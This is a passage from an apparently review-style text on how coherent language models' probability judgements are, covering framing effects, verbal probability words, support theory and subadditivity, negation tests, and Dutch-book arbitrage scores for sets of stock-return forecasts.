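A model therefore gets a full score if it reverses its choice when prizes become losses. An agent that maximizes its average payoff will do this, but a coherent agent can fail. Suppose an agent prefers a certain 3,500 to an 80% chance of 5,000, and would also rather lose 3,500 for certain than face an 80% chance of losing 5,000. It scores zero on that pair, although an ordinary dislike of risk explains both choices. The result shows that reasoning models calculate average payoffs, but it does not prove that they ignore wording.

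Calculating averages would not settle the outbreak problem either, because both programmes save 200 people on average. The wording could still influence a model that works this out. Payne's results are consistent with this possibility. Payne gave five models choices among three options with equal average payoffs, and framing affected the two that reasoned at length, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, at least as much as the others. By Payne's count, o3 calculated the averages correctly in about 85% of its answers to military scenarios, but still took somewhat more risk under loss framing.

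However, Payne's frames changed the situation as well as the wording. In a championship game with two minutes left, the model's team was tied in the gain version and trailed by 15 points in the loss version. The five models chose the riskiest tactic in 0.8% of replies when tied and in 85.6% when trailing. A certain half-point is nearly worthless to a team 15 points behind, so taking more risk when trailing may simply be good judgement. In a scenario about changing careers, the models instead chose the safe option more often under loss framing. When Payne restated the problems in mathematical symbols, GPT-4o and o3 answered that the options were equal every time, but this change removed the story as well as the frame.

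Ge and colleagues trace the difference between conversational and reasoning models to training in mathematical reasoning. They compared pairs of open models with a common origin. The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, and the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. The ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way. The researchers also tested Olmo after each stage of its later training. Neither preference tuning nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect, which suggests that the difference arises earlier, when developers train the model on example answers.

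The pairs don't completely isolate mathematical training. The thinking versions also reason before they answer, and that reasoning may matter more than the training that taught it. Olmo's conversational version also builds on the thinking version's first training stage. If training on worked reasoning produces the more consistent choices, later conversational training can apparently undo that effect.

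### Stated odds and past outcomes

People choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. To study a similar gap in language models, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from the same gambles.

All seven leading commercial models then moved away from maximizing the average payoff. The change was large for the conversational models but small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the open reasoning models also changed sharply, so the consistency that comes with reasoning seems to depend partly on having explicit numbers. The human participants instead came closer to maximizing the average payoff.

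A list of outcomes doesn't carry the same information as the stated odds. With a 10% chance of winning, 20 draws will contain no wins about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A model that reads a list with no wins should value the gamble less than one that reads "10%". Even a typical list leaves the true odds uncertain, which again introduces ambiguity. Many models came closer to maximizing the average payoff with 100 outcomes than with 20, as both explanations would predict. A stricter test would compare each list with a sentence that states its totals, such as "2 wins in 20 tries".

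### The same probability as success or failure

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, varied the description of the event while keeping the decision the same. In a typical scenario, a user considers investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. One prompt gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that it will not. The researchers wrote 240 such scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal disputes, with chances of success of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

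The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, at 63.3%, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, at 21.6%. Reasoning did not clearly reduce the effect, since the rates were 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the frame-insensitive group in the experiment by Ge and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 22.8% of cases.

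The models' advice was less favourable when the prompt mentioned failure instead of success. Of all the changes in advice, 92% were from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". Only 0.6% of cases went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. The models also rated the action as riskier when the prompt mentioned failure, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20% but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%.

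Either kind of framing could explain these results. A prompt that mentions only failure may make success seem less likely, or it may make the harm from failure weigh more heavily. The results don't include the models' probabilities of success, so they can't show which explanation is right. Asking for that probability after each version would help. If a model gave 60% both times but still changed its advice, its probabilities would be consistent and the wording would be affecting its values.

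There is less evidence about stated probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that a model's estimates stayed largely stable under ordinary paraphrases but could change when the same evidence was presented in a different order.

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 scenarios. The first was an instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. The second, which they call probability canonicalization, replaced the original sentence with one that states both probabilities.

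| Prompt | Advice that changed between frames |
|---|---|
| Original template | 36.8% |
| Conversational wording | 34.2% |
| Conversational wording with the instruction | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% |

When the researchers repeated the same conversational prompt, the answers differed 7.1% of the time, so stating both probabilities reduced the effect to the level of random variation. This was almost inevitable because the success and failure versions both become the same sentence, which gives a 60% probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it will not. Since the models received identical prompts, this result does not show whether they had become less sensitive to framing. The explicit instruction removed only a third of the effect, which is more informative.

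The rewriting is still useful if software can reliably find and restate the probabilities in a user's question. It makes the advice consistent but not necessarily correct. Someone also has to choose the standard sentence. The one in the experiment mentions success first, and putting failure first might lead to different advice.

### How much "likely" is worth

The probability that a model attaches to a word expressing chance depends on how researchers measure it. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* infers it from the bets described earlier, in which a model chooses between a chance of winning $100 described in words and one given as a percentage. The percentage runs from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points, with 256 repetitions at each step. The word's value is the percentage at which the model picks each bet half the time. If the model picks the percentage bet in 96 runs at 45% and in 160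 runs at 55%, a straight line between these points gives a value of 50%.

Models ranked the 14 expressions tested in mostly the same order but gave them different values. Qwen2.5-32B treated "likely" as a 65% chance, while Qwen2.5-7B treated it as a 5% chance and "uncertain" as 36%. Many of the lowest values are only limits. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always preferred the stated chance to "unlikely", "doubtful" and "very unlikely", so all three were placed at about 2.5%, below the smallest chance offered.

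The researchers then replaced the numbers in a set of lotteries with words that supposedly had the same values. This changed the models' choices and the estimates of their attitudes to losses and probabilities. Mistral-7B's loss aversion was 0.57 with numbers and between 0.01 and 2.26 with words, on a scale where values above 1 mean that losses count for more than gains.

This instability is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the substitutions were poor. The values of the words for an outcome and its alternative did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled them. For Llama 3.1 8B, "likely" stood for 30% and "almost certain" for 70% in the same lottery, which no ordinary reader would understand as intended. For Qwen2.5-32B, the words that stood for 10% and 90% had rescaled values of about 32% and 68%, so the model faced different odds as well as different wording.

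Asking models directly for a number gives much steadier results. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions. The models' average values were in the same order as people's and mostly close to them, though somewhat higher. The exception was "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree most about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

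The two methods differ most clearly on opposite words. In the direct test, the average values of "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people. In the betting test, they added up to 53 for GPT-5-Mini and 48 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a large shortfall from 100 suggests that models discount a bet because its odds are vague, as an ambiguity-averse agent would, in addition to any difference in how they interpret the words. However, the two studies used different models, and the words are not exact complements.

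A word can have yet another value when a model uses it to describe its own confidence. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical values for 115 expressions and used them to convert the hedges in models' answers into numbers. These numbers ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. The researchers therefore fitted new values for each model, based on how often its answers containing each expression were correct. These values can improve predictions of a model's accuracy, but they measure how reliable its answers are when the word appears. They need not match the number the model would give for the word or the odds at which it would bet.

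## Whether the parts add up to the whole

Dividing an event into cases changes its description but not its probability. If there are only three candidates for a job, "someone else will get the job" and "one of the other two candidates will get the job" cover the same outcomes, so coherent probabilities for them must be equal. People break this rule systematically. Language models break it too, though not always in the same direction.

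### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described the human pattern in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The probability a person gives to A, when the alternative is B, is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

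The theory assumes that a vague description has at most as much support as a list of the cases it covers, and usually less, because people don't think of every case unprompted. Suppose three equally strong candidates apply for a job, and each has a support of 1. "Someone else" covers two of them but names neither, so its support might be 1.5 instead of 2. A person would then give each candidate a probability of 1/2.5 = 0.40. Three predictions follow:

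- An event and its complement sum to 1. The person gives "someone else" 1.5/2.5 = 0.60, and 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.
- Three or more exhaustive cases sum to more than 1. Here the three candidates sum to 1.20. Psychologists call this subadditivity.
- Spelling out an event's parts, known as unpacking, raises its probability. "One of the other two" has a support of 2, so its probability is 2/3, up from 0.60.

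*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky on the last prediction. People judged death by murder more probable when the question divided it into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance. Rottenstreich and Tversky attributed this to availability, meaning that more specific wording makes examples easier to recall.

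### The pull towards equal shares

The cases a question lists can also anchor people's probabilities. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probabilities lean towards a uniform distribution over the listed cases, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed case an equal probability, and then adjust too little for what they know.

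*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives the example of estimating the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. A person may start from 1/2 if they consider only whether Sunday will be hotter than the rest, or from 1/7 if they compare it with each of the other six days.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the judgement as a mixture of evidence and equal shares. If e(A) is the probability that the evidence alone would suggest, n is the number of listed cases and λ is the weight on the evidence, the answer can be written as

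λ × e(A) + (1 − λ)/n.

With λ = 0.6 and e(A) = 0.1, the answer is 0.26 when A is one of two cases and 0.14 when it is one of five.

The answers within any single list add up to 1, because both the evidence-based probabilities and the equal shares do. The incoherence appears only when someone compares two lists. A tester who asks for only one complete distribution will therefore never detect it, however strong the pull toward equal shares.

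### Probability identities in four older models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, brought this kind of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They wrote 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society, all set in 2025. For each pair, they asked for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", and each event without the other, in separate questions. They then combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero for any coherent probabilities. Three typical ones are:

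| Expression | Added terms minus subtracted terms |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 |

In experiments on people, expressions of the first type average about zero, those with one surplus term are positive, and those with two are about twice as large. All four models deviated in the same way. The larger model in each family came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

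Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. Answers with an average near 0.5 varied most and answers near 0 or 1 varied least, so variance plotted against the mean forms an upside-down U, as it does for human judgements.

### Why a pull towards one half inflates long lists

Two accounts of human judgement explain these patterns without giving up on coherent beliefs. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, imagine a person who estimates a probability by recalling past episodes and counting those in which the event occurred. The person misreads each episode with a small probability d, taking a yes for a no or a no for a yes. If the true share of episodes is P, the average estimate is

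P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

Misreading pulls every estimate towards 1/2. With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.66 for a true share of 0.7, 0.18 for a share of 0.1 and exactly 0.5 for a share of 0.5. The effect on a sum depends on how many cases it contains:

| True shares | Average estimates | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.66, 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.58, 0.34, 0.18 | 1.10 |
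| Ten cases of 0.1 | 0.18 each | 1.80 |

Each case gains d and loses 2d times its true share. The true shares of exhaustive cases add up to 1, so n cases lose 2d in total and gain nd, which makes their sum 1 + (n − 2)d. The sum is 1 for two complements and rises by d with each further case. The same arithmetic explains the identities, where the true shares cancel and leave d for each surplus term. The expressions in the previous table therefore average 0, d and 2d.

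Costello and Watts regard this cancellation as their main evidence. In two experiments, people's separate judgements of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" were biased, but combining them in the first expression gave an average close to zero. If people ignored the rules of probability, there would be no reason to expect their errors to cancel so closely. Costello and Watts also object that support theory must assume that complements sum to 1, whereas their model derives this.

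The Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces misreading with caution about small samples. A person imagines N instances, counts those in which the event happens and combines the count with a prior that favours neither yes nor no. If θ is the underlying probability and β measures the strength of the prior, the average answer is

(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, which is the misreading formula with d = 0.1. The two formulas agree whenever d = β/(N + 2β), so average answers alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. An ignorance prior also gives this formula, with d = (1 − λ)/2, if people treat every yes-or-no question as a list of two cases.

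Variation between repeated answers is more informative. The sampler's variance is N × θ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)². In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.14 when θ is 0.5, about 0.08 when it is 0.1 and zero when it is 0 or 1, which produces the upside-down U. In Costello and Watts's original model, the person reads every stored episode, so the variance is the same for all events. But if the person reads only a random sample of episodes, that model also produces the U. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data do not qualitatively separate the two accounts.

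Zhu and Griffiths favour the sampler because of how language models learn. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is equivalent to averaging over the hidden processes that could have produced the text, weighted by how well each one fits. They conjecture that a written probability may arise from such an average. This assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which they concede may not hold for tokens, and that the probabilities models write match their estimates. A habit of hedging, learned from cautious human writers, would produce the same average answers without sampling.

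### Complements in seven models

Both accounts predict that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1 on average. Zhu and Griffiths did not ask about plain negations, but Freedman and Toni did in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025). They used GPT-4o to generate uncertain claims, such as historical and scientific conjectures, along with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each. After filtering and manual checks, 517 claims remained.

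GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to more than 10 percentage points above or below 100% in 59% of pairs, and Llama 3 8B's did so in 94%. Averaged over seven models, this happened in 72.1% of pairs with a direct question and 72.7% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". When a claim was made more specific, GPT-4o gave it a lower probability than the original only 66% of the time.

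These rates probably overstate the systematic error. Freedman and Toni scored the size of each gap regardless of its direction. They averaged five replies per question to reduce random variation, but didn't measure how much of the gap it caused. When they compared specific claims with more general ones, they counted ties as failures, which penalizes a model that gives round numbers. Their prompt also encouraged moderate probabilities when in doubt, which could make it harder to distinguish the specific claims from the general ones. But if that instruction pulls answers symmetrically towards 1/2, it can't explain the complement failures.

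### Ten linked questions about one text

Li and colleagues designed a test that better separates these possibilities. Besides Qwen3.8-27B, they tested Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions.

The test has 160 items. A hundred come from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 come from PubMedQA, where the task is to decide whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, a no or neither. Every question explains the three labels and states that exactly one applies. For each label X, Li and colleagues asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. A multiple-choice question brought the total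 to ten per item. They sent each question separately. These are the main results for the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, and for the three labels of each item:

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the pair's sum and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of the pair | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
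| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | about 1.03 |

Qwen's first-token readout gave both a statement and its negation a probability below 0.5 in 196 of 480 pairs. Software that treated probabilities above 0.5 as "yes" and those below 0.5 as "no" would have rejected both statements in each of these pairs.

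Random variation explains little of this. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice, and its two answers differed by 0.012 on average. A perfectly coherent system with that much variation would show an average gap of 0.013, which they call the noise floor. Jev's gap is about five times as large. The floor for Qwen's first-token readout, estimated from 20 items, was 0.006.

The difference between the systems remained when the researchers tested other explanations. To test whether Jev was just more confident, they compared the 253 pairs in which both systems gave similar probabilities to the original statement. On those pairs, Jev's gap was 0.028 and Qwen's first-token gap was 0.257. Double negatives could also have contributed, since labels such as "contradiction" turn a negation into one, but leaving those labels out raised Qwen's gap to 0.385.

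Qwen's written answers were close to coherent more often than Jev's, but Qwen's failures were larger. This is partly because of rounding. The 960 written answers took only eight different values, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. If the model gives one of these two values to a statement and the other to its negation, the sum is exactly 1, but if it gives 0.95 to both, the sum is 1.90.

Neither system showed the unpacking effect that support theory predicts, in which asking whether the label is "either Y or Z" produces a higher probability than asking whether it is "not X". The either-or question produced a lower probability, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen's first-token readout. Li and colleagues did not ask for written answers to the either-or questions.

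### Which account fits which pattern

Exactly one label applies to each item, so the probabilities of the three labels must average 1/3, and those of their complements 2/3, whatever the right answers are. Li and colleagues used this in an exploratory analysis to locate the bias in particular kinds of question. The table gives their average probabilities, with an added column for a pull towards 1/2 of d = 0.14, chosen to match Jev's answers in the top row:

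| Question | Coherent average | Pull towards 1/2 | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.38 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.62 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.62 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's answers about single labels and either-or statements almost exactly match the predictions of the noise accounts. The pull raises the sum of the three labels' probabilities by d, or 0.14, while the probabilities of one label and of the either-or statement covering the other two sum to 1.004. Only answers to questions worded with "not" depart from the predictions. Jev gives the same event a probability 0.05 higher when the question uses "not" than when it lists the event's cases, and neither noise account distinguishes between two descriptions of one event.

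Support theory fits Jev less well than the sums suggest. If the three labels have equal support and each receives 0.38, the theory implies 0.62 for "not X" and 0.67 for "Y or Z". Jev's averages are the other way round. Support theory explains both the inflated three-way sum and the unpacking effect by the weak support of the vague complement, so a system that shows only one of them needs a different explanation. The test may also have left little to unpack, because each question defined all three labels, whereas the murder question in the human experiment could remind people of cases they had overlooked.

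Two further results suggest that the noise accounts are not a full explanation. When Jev was least certain about a label, giving it a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, its probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 1.13 on average. A pull towards 1/2 should leave the sum at 1 at every level of confidence. Jev's answers also vary too little for a simple sampler. With a uniform prior, a pull of 0.14 implies about five samples, so repeated answers about an event with a probability of 1/3 should differ by roughly 0.17 on average, but they differed by 0.012. The pull therefore seems to be a fixed feature of Jev's answers rather than a by-product of drawing a few samples.

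Qwen's first-token readout fits none of the human patterns. Its averages are between 65% and 75% of the coherent values for all three kinds of question, which looks like a bias towards "no" that would make every sum too small, whether it covers two cases or three. The either-or questions had the lowest averages relative to the coherent value, so trouble with the word "not" does not fully explain the effect. Some of the shortfall on either-or questions may come from the readout, because "yes" and "no" together had less than 0.8 of the token probability in 30% of them. Excluding that 30% reduced the average gap between 1 and the sum for a label and its either-or complement from 0.343 to 0.278.

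Qwen's written answers show almost no subadditivity. Their single-label average is close to 1/3, and nearly all of the excess in the pairs comes from negated statements. So Qwen undervalues negations in one readout and overvalues them in the other. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a failure like this may reflect the phrasing or the evaluation method rather than a lack of underlying ability. Qwen's case supports the warning, but the probabilities from both readouts are still incoherent for a user who acts on them.

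Rescaling a model's separate yes-or-no answers to sum to 1 does not recover the probabilities it gives when given all the options together. Li and colleagues divided each system's three yes-or-no answers by their sum and compared the results with its answers to the multiple-choice question. The two sets of probabilities still differed by 0.096 per label for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen's first-token readout.

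### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

The most coherent answers so far come from GPT-5. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) repeats a study that asked Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, told it the participant's age, gender, education and home state, and asked it 78 questions per run.

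| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 1, Trump wins a state + Biden wins it | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1, four joint outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

A pull towards 1/2 would leave the two-way sums unchanged but raise the sums over the four joint outcomes by 2d, so GPT-5's answers show practically no such pull. The pull alone can't explain the human gap, because a person who answered 1/2 to all four questions would be off by 1, and the average participant was off by 1.25.

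However, GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers, which the researchers kept visible to imitate human working memory. The six questions about single states came first in every run, so all its earlier answers to them were still visible. When GPT-5 had given Trump 70% in Ohio and was then asked about Biden's chances there, it could subtract 70 from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues expect that the memory window had only a minor effect, but they did not vary its length.

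Li and colleagues cite this result as a sign that larger or reasoning models may be more coherent than Qwen. The comparison is unfair because Qwen answered each question without seeing the others. As *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out, separate calls create separate contexts, and the axioms alone do not require answers from different contexts to agree. Agreement within one conversation shows that a model can keep its numbers consistent when it sees them, but agreement across conversations would be better evidence that all its answers come from one set of probabilities.

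Even when it could see its earlier answers, GPT-5 judged a joint event more likely than one of its parts in nearly a fifth of cases. In nearly all of these cases, the joint event's probability exceeded that of only one part, and the excess was small on average. Knowledge of the actual result doesn't explain the low error rate, because in a version about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, the error rate for joint events fell to 12.9% and the probabilities of complementary events were as coherent as before.

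The numbers that models assign to opposite words are weaker evidence of the same kind. Petridis and colleagues tested four pairs of opposites, including "likely" and "unlikely", and found that the models' values for each pair came closer than people's to adding up to 100.

### Whether models lean towards equal shares

We found no direct test of partition dependence in language models. A researcher could test for it by asking a model for the probability of the same event in lists of different lengths and checking whether the answer moves towards 1/n, where n is the number of outcomes in the list.

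The closest published work is *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, which divides a population into finer and finer groups, asks models for an estimate about each group and combines the results. The combined estimates depend on how finely the population is divided, and are often closer to human reference data than a direct estimate for the whole population. This doesn't show that models lean towards giving listed cases equal probabilities, because they answer about one group at a time instead of dividing probability among listed cases.

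Jev's results are compatible with such a lean. Its yes-or-no answers about a single label average 0.38, and its multiple-choice answers must average 0.33, as expected if it started from 1/2 with two cases and from 1/3 with three. But the noise accounts predict the same yes-or-no average, and Li and colleagues never varied the number of labels.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, instructs them in its prompt to let the evidence move multiple-choice probabilities away from "a reflexive uniform split". Its designers evidently thought this habit worth guarding against, but the instruction doesn't show how common it is.

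When models pick an option instead of writing probabilities, they tend to favour one option heavily rather than treat the options equally. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated* (Lovering, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini often picks the first of two options and Llama 3.1 8B the second, whatever odds the text implies. In a follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, GPT-5.2 put nearly all its token probability on the likelier option. A first-token test could therefore miss a bias towards equal probabilities that appears in the written numbers, and any test would have to rotate the order of the cases.

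The test would also have to control for the information that the list itself gives. Naming four other candidates suggests that all four are serious, so a model could reasonably lower its probability for the fifth. To avoid this, the tester could describe all five candidates in every version and change only how the answer options group them. In the earlier example, an event received a probability of 0.26 in a list of two and 0.14 in a list of five. The difference of 0.12, divided by 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3, gives a weight of 0.4 on equal shares. A coherent model would give the same probability both times, so its weight would be zero.

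## Betting against a model's whole set of forecasts

The tests so far check one relation at a time, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. A set of related forecasts can pass every small check and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives each of three mutually exclusive outcomes a probability of 0.4. Any two of these probabilities sum to 0.8, which is possible, but all three sum to 1.2, which exceeds the maximum of 1. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore scores a whole set of forecasts by the largest amount a bettor could be certain to win against it. By the Dutch book theorem, this amount is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

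### Finding the best set of bets

The calculation starts by dividing the possibilities into atoms, the smallest cases that the questions distinguish. Exactly one atom turns out to be true, and every event is a set of atoms. The incidence matrix M has a row for each event and a column for each atom. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 otherwise.

Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The bettor buys bᵢ tickets on event i from the model, or sells them to it if bᵢ is negative. If atom j is true, the bettor gains

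Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The bettor looks for the largest gain t that is safe in every atom. This means choosing the bets and t to

maximize t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every atom j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The last condition limits the bettor to one ticket in total, because otherwise doubling every bet would double the gain. The arbitrage profit is the largest achievable t. It is never negative, since the bettor can always decline to bet. Finding it is a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software solves exactly.

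In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gives probabilities for two ranges in which a stock's return might fall, and for the event that it falls in either. The ranges don't overlap, so there are three atoms:

| Event | Model's probability | Return in first range | Return in second range | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First range | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second range | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
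| Either range | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, so the third probability, for "either range", is too high by 0.0334. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each range, for $0.2611 in total, and sells the model a third of a ticket on "either range" for $0.2722. If the return falls in one of the two ranges, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on that range and owes the model the same amount on the combined ticket. If it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays out. The bettor gains about $0.011 in every case.

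### The distance to the nearest coherent forecast

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose best value is the same. Here the dual is to find the coherent forecast closest to the model's answers. If πⱼ is the probability of atom j, the arbitrage profit equals

min over π of maxᵢ |pᵢ − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ|.

The sum is the probability that π implies for event i. The profit is therefore the smallest amount d such that the model could make its forecasts coherent by changing each one by at most d. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, which are coherent apart from rounding. Three changes of less than 0.0111 each would be too small to close the gap of 0.0334.

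The equivalence is an old result, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose an opponent picks the true atom to minimize the bettor's gain. Letting the opponent pick at random, with probabilities π, doesn't change the bettor's worst-case gain, because an average of gains is never below the lowest of them. The minimax theorem then guarantees the same result whichever side commits first. If the opponent commits first, the bettor knows π and should put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under π. The bettor's average gain is that gap, so the opponent chooses the π that minimizes the largest gap.

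The dual also shows that if the profit is, say, 0.20, every coherent set of probabilities differs from the forecasts by at least 0.20 on at least one event. If the events have true chances, those chances are coherent, so at least one forecast differs from its true chance by at least 0.20.

The test covers every consequence of the probability axioms for the events in question. Andrews points out that if a model passes it, no further analysis of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. But the number of atoms can grow quickly. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million, one for each combination of answers. Dragonevskiy notes that checking coherence is NP-complete for arbitrary collections of logically related statements, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Testers therefore use small sets of events whose relations they know in advance.

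### Fifteen models and one hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date. The prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. It defined four ranges for the next day's return, from "below −1" to "at least 1". These ranges, the atoms, form 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability of one event per request, to four decimal places.

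The mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was about 40 times the maximum that rounding to four decimals could produce. Mistral's profit means that, on a typical stock-day, at least one of its 14 forecasts was about 20 percentage points away from any coherent set. The other models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

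The models' profits differed by a factor of nearly 100, but their accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores all between 0.1966 and 0.2157. The scores were close mainly because nobody can predict the next day's return well. If the four ranges were equally likely, a forecaster who gave every event its exact probability would still have an average Brier score of 0.214 over the 14 events. Forecast errors add little to this average. Missing the true probability of one event by 0.20 adds 0.04 to the expected squared error for that event, but only about 0.003 to the average over all 14.

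Even so, the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.9143, where 1 would mean identical rankings. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Both traits could result from a general ability to work with numbers, so this does not show that coherence made the models accurate. Several of the 15 models come from the same families, so they are not 15 independent observations.

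The ranking depends on the settings as well as the models. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default amount of reasoning, and a model that reasons little by default may do better when asked to reason more. They acknowledge that other ways of asking the questions might change the ranking.

Unlike a Brier score, this score doesn't require outcomes, so it can also be computed for events that are still far off. For questions about a single trading day two, five or ten years after the forecast date, the mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077.

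### What makes the forecasts more or less coherent

Of the 365,100 answers in the study, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar used this model to find out which features of a question affect coherence.

Incoherence was greater when the forecasts covered more days or more stocks. A larger set of events gives the bettor more tickets to choose from, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set of eight events contained four ranges for one stock and four combinations of a range for that stock with a range for another. In the linked sets, the four combinations covered every way in which the first stock could fall in one particular range, so their probabilities had to sum to the probability of that range. In the dispersed sets, the combinations belonged to different ranges, so their probabilities did not have to sum to any particular value. The bettor's profit was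 0.00097 higher in the linked sets. A similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021, which is about equal to the average profit from betting against the model on the 14 basic events.

Any forecaster that makes small errors would show part of this increase. A linked set has to satisfy one more exact equation, which small errors almost always break. The dispersed sets mostly require only that a combination be no more likely than the range it belongs to, which leaves room for error. The result therefore shows that incoherence becomes easier to exploit as events become more closely related, but not necessarily that the model's individual answers get worse.

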